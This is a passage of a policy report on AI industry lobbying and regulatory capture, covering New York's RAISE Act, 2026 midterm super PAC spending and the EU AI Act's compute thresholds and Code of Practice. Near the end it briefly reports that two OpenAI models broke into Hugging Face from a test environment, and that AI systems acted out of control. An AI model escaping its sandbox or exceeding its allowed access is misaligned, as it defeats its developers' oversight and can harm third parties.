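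The best-documented request from industry was for Hochul to remove the release ban, which lobbyists considered vague and feared would stifle innovation (WSHU, 2025). In her signing memorandum, Hochul similarly objected that the bill imposed duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The complaint has some force, since a developer could not know which risks a court would call unreasonable. The sponsors answered that without the ban, a company could find a serious danger in its own tests and release the model anyway. Instead of the ban, the final law, like SB 53, relies on safety frameworks that developers write themselves.

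The evidence on the other changes is thinner. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported only that Hochul's draft removed key provisions the industry disliked. The revenue test helped companies that spend heavily on training before they have much to sell, but not OpenAI or Google, which easily exceed it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names Safe Superintelligence as a likely example of a company that benefited. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Safe Superintelligence and opposed the bill, but there is no public evidence that it asked for the revenue test.

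The industry had outside audits removed from SB 53, but they were not at issue in the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a compulsory annual audit, but the bill the legislature passed does not include one.

The new office is another place to lobby. It can write regulations, including extra reporting duties, and the developers it oversees pay its costs in proportion. The FDA also depends on company fees, but Congress has to renew those periodically. New York's law has no renewal date, which should give the companies less leverage.

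### Who lobbied in Albany

Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked for a veto. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising, Transformer found. Transformer put the group's total spending against AI rules in the state at $300,000 or more. If spending $300,000 raised the chance of a weaker law by 2 percentage points, it would break even if the weaker law were worth $15 million to the industry.

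Bores said he had sent the leading AI companies drafts well before introducing the bill. Some gave detailed comments, but certain Californian venture capital groups declined to do so and later spent money trying to kill it. The bill's supporters, who included labour groups, some investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, had resources too, and a poll found 84 per cent of New Yorkers in favour. Hochul benefited from fundraisers on both sides, according to The American Prospect, which thought she sided with the technology companies in the end.

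The removal of the release ban is the strongest candidate for corrosive capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the industry asked for it and got it. But Hochul had her own reasons, and consistency with California saves every developer some work. As with SB 53's audits, this would be weak capture at most.

### Overriding the states

A company that sells the same model everywhere can face a new AI bill in every state each year. At the American Innovators Network's $300,000 a state, fighting in all fifty would cost one group $15 million a year, and a single defeat could still leave its members with a strict law to follow. A federal law that preempts state rules would settle the matter in Congress.

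The industry also argues publicly for preemption, saying that 50 different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. Bores and Gounardes agreed that a federal standard would be better than state laws, but they disagreed with the industry about what to do until Congress passed one.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied a similar moratorium to federal broadband money. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn but gave up in early December.

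Technology companies lost these fights despite their money, and the theory of group size helps explain why. The people who benefit from a safety rule are hard to organise, but preemption takes power from governors, attorneys general and state legislators, who are few, well organised and in constant contact with Congress. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to oppose the moratorium.

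On 11 December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the government could argue that disclosure requirements are compelled speech, or that one state's rules in effect dictate how a company manages its models everywhere. Federal agencies could also withhold money from states that kept their laws. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so each of these challenges would have to succeed in court.

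Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and SB 53 took effect in California the next month. The order may have added to the pressure for a milder text, since Hochul's narrower draft became public the day Trump signed the order. But the lobbying in Albany and Hochul's preference for SB 53's wording, which Lapowsky reported, are enough to explain the milder text without the order.

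New York also weakened the case for federal preemption by copying California's law, because it is harder to complain of a patchwork when two large states have nearly the same rules. According to the San Francisco Public Press, lobbyists for large technology firms got language from governors that they had failed to get in Washington. They did not end state regulation, but a company can largely comply with both laws using one set of documents.

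### Leading the Future

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate's vote. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists its backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the network wanted a single national framework in place of state laws and aimed to defeat lawmakers who pushed for tougher rules.

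By the end of 2025, the network had raised $50.8 million, about half of the $100 million announced at the launch. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million of that total. Two donors therefore supplied almost half the money for a campaign that would benefit every AI company, which is how Olson expected small groups to work.

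On the other side, Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a non-profit group linked to Public First, a rival network that favours tighter regulation. Anthropic's terms bar the group from spending that money on elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave Public First's network $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic's gift can still help the group's election work indirectly, because a group whose policy work is already funded can ask other donors for election money. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

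Other groups joined them. By mid-October, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53.

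### The race for Bores's seat in Congress

Bores ran in 2026 for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, 29 per cent of all its spending up to mid-October, according to Hashim and Irwin. If that lowered the odds of a stricter national rule by 2 percentage points, it would pay for itself on a rule that would cost the donors' companies $410 million. Frontier developers and their investors could plausibly face a cost that large, and the spending might also discourage other politicians from sponsoring similar bills.

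Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. If the two counts are comparable, about $13 million of that supported him, so his side outspent his opponents by roughly eight to five. Bores still lost the crowded Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026).

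Leading the Future could count the result as a win, but Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending had helped put AI on voters' minds. Nobody can tell from the result alone whether the attacks hurt Bores, the support helped, or voters simply preferred Lasher.

### Totals and the November results

No published figures give each side's spending for the whole election. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) cites the writer Molly White's tracker, which shows that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races by mid-August. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries alone. Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million in total by mid-October, so Public First's network must have spent at least $22 million on primaries if both counts cover the same groups. The two sides'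 spending was closer to equal than Leading the Future's launch suggested.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports a larger sum, more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the midterms. The total includes money from both Anthropic and its opponents, and some of it went to groups that do not disclose their donors. The centre campaigns for limits on election spending.

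Leading the Future and its offshoot Building the Future, which supports data centres, reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin wrote that Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million after a backlash among OpenAI's staff, and Conway reportedly regretted donating. Hashim and Irwin's publication, Transformer, says its own reporting helped provoke the backlash, so it is not neutral, but the filings are public. The network still had more than $20 million in hand by their count, or $34 million according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis.

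Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, where control of Congress was at stake. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Democrats won control of Congress in November. Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed lost their races, as did the super PACs' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

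Crypto groups account for most of the money that crypto and AI super PACs spent on losing races. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that these super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Her later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), puts crypto's total spending at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The crypto groups spent $58.6 million on just three of their defeats.

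### Rich companies on opposite sides

Anthropic and OpenAI's president have paid for opposing campaigns, even though SB 53 and the RAISE Act put the same duties on both companies. On cost alone, both should want weaker laws. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture by frightening people about AI. On that view, Anthropic is one of Yandle's bootleggers, and its safety staff give it an advantage over rivals who would have to hire their own.

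That explanation is a poor fit for the laws Anthropic backed. Because of its revenue test, SB 53 shuts out few newcomers, and OpenAI and Google can easily afford to comply. Anthropic's support could also come from conviction, from the commercial value of a reputation for caution, or from a wish to settle on a mild law before a harsher one passes. These motives would all lead to the same donations, and the available evidence cannot show which of them explains Anthropic's support.

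Wilson would call a fight with money on both sides interest-group politics, though he would expect each side to have a concentrated stake. Here much of the money for safety rules came from people who were not protecting a particular market. Hashim and Irwin say some of it came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The inequality used to predict lobbying treats a company as one actor with one stake, but OpenAI's president and some of its staff backed opposing sides. Skilled researchers are few and costly to replace, so they are well placed to organise inside a firm even when the public outside it is not.

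### Voters and a diffuse benefit

Wilson argues that a rule with diffuse benefits has to become a public cause to pass, and AI safety became one in 2026. Hashim and Irwin attribute this to a series of incidents in which AI systems acted out of control, and they argue that voters' wish for regulation was stronger than any amount of election money.

Much of the anger, however, was about data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to them shaped several key races. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. A data centre puts its costs on its neighbours, who know one another and can go to the same council meeting. This part of the backlash therefore fits Olson and Wilson's theory that concentrated costs produce organised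 opposition. It probably helped safety rules by making the whole industry unpopular, but a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on incident reports or compute thresholds.

### What election results can prove

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's late spending also went mostly to uncompetitive races. It included $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. That spending makes little sense as an effort to elect opponents of regulation, and more sense as a way to be on good terms with someone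 who would win anyway.

Losses are also hard to interpret. The AI groups' Republican candidates ran in a year when Democrats took both houses, and they might have lost by more without the money. Estimating the money's effect would require a comparison with similar candidates who received none, but super PACs choose candidates for reasons that also affect their chances of winning.

The election results also don't show how the spending affected lawmakers who were never targets. A state legislator who saw what Bores faced might decide not to introduce a bill, and a member of Congress might soften one in committee. Members who fear being seen as the industry's friend could now be taking a harder line on it, which the results wouldn't show either. Votes in the new Congress will be better evidence than the elections, especially if researchers compare members the super PACs supported or attacked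 with similar members they left alone.

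## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold and standards written with industry

California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets the threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models at a tenth of that, and it also lets officials decide whether those rules apply to an individual model. A company can therefore lobby over the general duties, the threshold, or the status of its own model.

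### Three designs in one law

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems, which companies and public bodies use in areas such as hiring, education and policing. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The company that puts the model on the EU market, which the Act calls the provider, must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

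Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks, which the European Commission takes to include loss of control over the model and threats to safety and fundamental rights. They must secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue then that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and the number of businesses that use it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.

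| Design | Where it appears in the Act | What a company can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform standard | Duties for every provider of a general-purpose model | Lighter wording, which helps all providers |
| Compute threshold | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | A higher number |
| Firm-specific decision | Commission rulings on single models | An exemption for its own model |

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine a provider 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Lobbying that lowered the probability of such a fine by 2 percentage points would save it €6 million on average.

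### The negotiations of 2023

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament's two lead negotiators suggested in March 2023 that systems like it should count as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 67 meetings on AI between members of the Parliament and lobbyists that month, the most in any month of the year to mid-October. Companies and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the 277 meetings in that period, and for 84 of the 97 that senior Commission officials held. The observatory campaigns against corporate influence, but its counts come from public records. They measure access, and officials writing technical rules have good reasons to meet the companies affected.

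In June the Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. Google told governments that the rules should cover only the most capable models in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts, then proposed on 13 October to regulate only the most capable models. According to the observatory, Microsoft made this proposal days before the press reported that negotiators were considering such a tier. The tier would have covered about ten providers, including Microsoft. Microsoft may have preferred a narrow rule that covered some of its models to a broad one that covered them all. Google wanted negotiators to drop the tier.

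The most effective opposition came from Europe. On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives ended a meeting early, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The three governments instead proposed codes of conduct, with no penalties at first (Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023)). They argued that the risk lay in how people used AI, not in the technology itself.

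Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for this position. Fortune (2023) reported that the German companies SAP and Bosch had funded Aleph Alpha, and that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had helped found Mistral, led Mistral's lobbying. O warned that the Parliament's text would in effect ban European language models.

The start-ups had a serious argument. Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, and Mistral had about 18 employees and had raised €105 million. But the governments' proposal would also have spared Google and OpenAI. Critics on Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that nobody outside the companies would have checked whether they kept their promises.

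In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties, with the strictest ones for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The three governments did not get the self-regulation they wanted, but the threshold at first spared their start-ups the strictest duties. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found four models above it at the end of 2023, none of them made by either start-up. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is just over the threshold.

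Mistral's lobbying fits the evidence from American manufacturing that firms behind the frontier may have the most to gain from politics. The result is harder to call capture, because France and Germany wanted AI companies of their own and might have taken the same position without lobbying.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing it is voluntary, but in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A provider that does not sign has to explain how else it will comply. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

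Providers got more access than anyone else. According to the Commission's account of the drafting, they had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the work because the Code was mainly addressed to providers. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, drew on interviews and lobbying papers and found that US companies made up almost half of those invited to the workshops. Other participants had to submit questions in advance and could not speak freely in meetings, and civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) later wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had let a few leading US companies see a late draft that others could not.

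Google, however, complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers. There is also a practical case for the workshops, since only developers know which tests they can run and how long those tests take. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

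Because the Code was voluntary, a provider could also threaten not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would refuse without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society participant told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the providers' signatures. Companies can't make this threat against a binding standard, because they have to comply with it.

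The drafts moved towards the companies' position. Google and Microsoft asked governments, in identical words, to remove large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess, and the third draft removed it. A duty to check the copyright status of data obtained from others became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the Parliament told the Commission in March that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that legislators had agreed.

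The companies had a legal argument for changing the text on discrimination. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and small models can discriminate too. The chairs may have accepted that argument on its merits. The investigators showed that the text changed after companies asked, but not why it changed. The evidence for capture is weaker here than for California's SB 53, where the legislature recorded that it had dropped audits to satisfy opponents.

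The investigators also questioned the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies as paying members. The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 (Euronews (2025)). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

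The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Euronews reported that about 26 companies signed at first, and the Commission's list has since shown 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had complained most loudly, refused to sign even the softer text. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed.

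Signatories also have a continuing role through a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. The taskforce should make its application more consistent, and it also gives signatories a regular channel to the office that can fine them.

### Technical standards

The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as accuracy and data quality. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards that turn these requirements into procedures a company can follow. Their members are national standards institutes, which send experts to the committees. If the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

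Committee work takes time, which companies can pay people to spend. A participant in such work told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that a company might have one employee in a group and six or seven consultants, who do not have to disclose their clients. The participant thought the process was "so captured" that the AI standards would not reflect the spirit of the Act. This is one anonymous account, given before the committees had finished any of the standards. Engineers from AI companies, however, are the people most likely to know whether a test is workable. The Commission can reject a weak standard, and it can write its own specifications if the committees fail to deliver.

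Free riding is less attractive in standard-setting than in ordinary lobbying. A company that stays away can still use the standard, but it loses its chance to shape a document that may fit its competitors' products better than its own. Large companies therefore have a reason to take part even when others would do the work. Charities and small firms have the same reason but less money to spend on taking part.

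The same committees will probably write the standard for general-purpose models. The Act lets providers rely on the Code only until a European standard exists, so companies unhappy with the Code may get another chance to change the rules.

### The Digital Omnibus

The standards were late. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Mistral, asked for a two-year postponement to simplify "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules (Value the Markets' *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply*). In November the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other help, with final deadlines in case these never came.

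That would have given companies on the standards committees a reason to work slowly. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
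| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The 40 companies got 12 to 16 months of the 24-month delay they wanted on the high-risk rules. The Omnibus also extended some exemptions for small companies to somewhat larger ones (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*). The delay went to manufacturers, employers and software firms across Europe rather than to the few developers of frontier models. Olson's theory would suggest the opposite. One likely reason is that the broad group had the support of national governments, while most frontier developers were American. Those developers also needed a delay less, because they had already helped write the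 Code.

The missing standards gave legislators a defensible reason for delay, since companies could not prepare properly for unfinished requirements. Critics on the other side thought the Omnibus did too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic. If so, the same companies will lobby for further changes before December 2027.

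Enforcement against model providers has started. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

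### How many models are above the threshold

Nobody outside the companies and the Commission knows how many models have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of December 2026. Epoch AI's list includes 33, plus 22 that may have passed that threshold, but it stops in mid-2025. xAI's Grok-3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were the only two of the 33 above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch has since estimated that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

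Kumar and Manning forecast the numbers in April 2025. They projected the world's total computing power for AI, estimated how much would go to training, and divided that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with the range they thought 90 per cent likely in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
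|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast held up for as long as it could be checked. The midpoint of its figures for 2024 and 2025 is 34 models, and Epoch's list had 33. That list had two models above 10^26 FLOP, and adding Grok 4 brings the total to three, the bottom of the forecast range for 2025. The median forecast for 2026 also includes two models above 10^27 FLOP. None is publicly known, though the range starts at zero.

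Epoch's own forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. That is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rest on Epoch's database, so they would share its errors.

Forecasts of model counts are also an imperfect guide to how many models the Act covers. Companies do not offer every model in Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act treats video generators as general-purpose. But a company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough also becomes a provider, which could add to the count.

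Even so, the trend matters for lobbying. By these forecasts, about as many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 as exceeded 10^25 at the end of 2024. To keep covering about two dozen models, the Commission would have had to raise the threshold roughly threefold each year.

### Why training compute says less about ability

While the threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, it can also miss capable ones, partly because algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold.

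Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, can also keep a model under the threshold. The Act counts the compute used to generate training data, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. In a hypothetical example, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train generates a trillion tokens for a smaller one, at 2 × 10^12 FLOP each, for a total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If training the smaller model takes another 10^24, its total is less than a third of the 10^25 threshold, although it may have gained much of the larger model's ability.

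Developers can also improve results by using more compute on each answer, as OpenAI did with o1, and that compute doesn't count towards the threshold. Epoch believes the small versions of OpenAI's reasoning models were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It could no longer estimate these models' training compute from their test scores, previously its main method for models whose developers disclosed little.

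Training compute still has advantages as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before a model exists, and larger runs still tend to produce more capable models. To cover the exceptions, the Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, but each designation is a decision about a specific firm, which creates the usual incentives to lobby.

### Who gains when the number moves

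Epoch's list gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of its 33 models. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, matching California, 23 of the 25 would lose their presumption of systemic risk, including every one from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral. The other two are from xAI and Anthropic. The list is old and some estimates are rough, but officials setting a new threshold would be deciding which of a handful of known companies still had models above it.

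Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest so far. According to their table, the number of new models covered each year would stay near 15. Automatic adjustment would remove a regular occasion for lobbying, as indexing does for banking thresholds. With Grok 4 as the largest model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and 19 of the 25 models would no longer be covered, including GPT-4 and both of Mistral's.

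But one company's training run would then change its competitors' legal duties, and a developer that kept its largest run secret would keep its rivals covered. The approach also assumes that a model's danger depends on its distance from the frontier, but a model that can help someone attack a power grid does not become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one.

Leaving the threshold at 10^25 also has drawbacks. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) put the price of a training run that size at tens of millions of dollars, and cheaper computing will bring it within reach of companies the negotiators never had in mind. The AI Office would have to supervise them all. Each would have a good argument that its model is ordinary by current standards, and the Act lets it make that argument to the Commission. If the Commission does not revise the threshold, it will have to decide more and more of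 these cases one company at a time.

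## What the cases share, and where pressure will fall on the bills in Congress

The eight cases cover firm-specific decisions, uniform standards and thresholds, and several of them combine two designs.

| Case and design | Who bore the cost | Who lobbied, and when | What they sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff exclusions: firm-specific decisions | Importers and metal users; US metal producers when a request succeeded | Applicants and objectors, while requests were pending | Relief for one product, or its refusal | Approvals tracked party donations for Chinese goods, not for metals |
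| Drug approval: firm-specific decisions under uniform deadlines | The company whose drug is waiting | Companies throughout testing and review; patient groups | Quicker approval, and priority vouchers since 2025 | Faster reviews; evidence on safety conflicts |
| AI chips: general caps, then licences | Nvidia, AMD and cloud companies | Many companies against the caps; Nvidia's chief executive over licences | An end to the caps; permission to sell the H20 and H200 | Caps dropped after four months; both chips allowed, for payment |
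| Federal review of models: firm-specific decisions | One developer at a time | Technology leaders before the order; Anthropic after its models were restricted | A narrower order; an end to the restriction | 30 days of government access, not a reported 90; restriction lifted after 18 days |
| Bank rules: size threshold | Banks near or above $50 billion | Mid-sized banks jointly, before the 2018 law | A $250 billion threshold | Congress agreed in 2018 |
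| California: compute threshold | A few large developers | Developers, investors and trade groups, from first draft to signature | No liability or outside audits | A veto, then a disclosure law without either |
| New York: compute threshold | The same developers | Trade groups, mostly after the bill passed; a super PAC in 2026 | No release ban; federal preemption | Ban removed; preemption failed in Congress |
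| EU AI Act: all three designs | Model providers; users of high-risk systems | Start-ups in 2023, providers during the drafting of the Code, 40 companies in 2025 | Voluntary rules, softer wording, delay | Binding duties, a softer Code, and 12 to 16 months' delay for high-risk rules |

When officials made firm-specific decisions, companies bargained with them privately for as long as the decisions continued. Officials had to decide on Nvidia's chips for China four times between April and December 2025. Drug companies meet FDA staff before a drug's first human trial and meet them again about the next one.

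Where a rule applied above a threshold, companies argued over the number and the definitions around it. Banks sought a higher number and got it. In California and New York, 10^26 FLOP stayed in every draft, but legislators changed the dollar tests that accompanied it, and companies put more effort into weakening the duties that large developers would face.

General rules drew opposition from many companies at once before they took effect. The dispute over the EU's Code of Practice then shifted to details of wording that few outsiders follow, such as what counts as a reasonable effort to check copyright.

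The table supports a stronger claim about how companies lobby than about whether they win. The general chip caps, for example, fell about as quickly as the H20 restriction. Governments also tend to rule case by case where a few firms have a great deal at stake, and those firms would lobby hard under any design.

Several cases do not fit the pattern well. Applicants' donations made no measurable difference to decisions on steel and aluminium tariff exclusions, although each request concerned one company. California start-ups far below the threshold fought SB 1047. A broad group of companies won the delay to the EU's high-risk rules, contrary to Olson's expectation. In New York, investors who disliked a general rule spent $8.2 million opposing one of its authors rather than trying to change its technical details.

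### What researchers expected

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) is the best early baseline for expert views on capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024, and asked which outcomes would amount to capture and how industry pursued them. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three raised the use of AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said that talk of entry barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not think US policy was already captured.

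Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews identified agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, as an important channel. They identified direct advocacy in 13 interviews and donations in only four. Andreessen Horowitz had just promised to fund like-minded candidates, and one expert reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The super PAC it helped to fund came a year and a half later. At the time of the interviews, no expert thought companies were trying to shape the structure of regulatory bodies, but there was hardly any regulator in place. By late 2026, the lobbying centred on who tests models and who can stop them.

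The sample was small and partly recruited through personal referrals, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The findings therefore reflect what informed outsiders expected. They were largely right on the main point, since the loss of audits in California and of a release ban in New York weakened the rules in both states.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news stories about AI and regulation and identified 249 instances of mechanisms that can produce capture. The count does not show how often lobbying happens or succeeds, because journalists write about conflicts and scandals and seldom hear about a quiet conversation over one licence. An attempt to influence policy also does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

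The philosopher Thomas Metcalf (2025) argued in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that the prospect of capture weighs strongly against most AI safety regulation. His argument is strongest against licences and other rules that could keep competitors out. It is much weaker against a duty to publish safety plans, where the more likely danger is corrosive capture, in which firms get the duty weakened or, at the extreme, repealed.

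### Have AI companies asked for barriers to entry?

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers instead of models, claimed in 2025 that technology firms have rarely sought barriers to entry. The cases mostly support his claim as it applies to domestic newcomers. In the AI cases, companies usually asked for fewer duties, later deadlines or less strict wording. The revenue tests in SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt small developers, and Microsoft lobbied against the chip caps even though they would have burdened its foreign rivals more.

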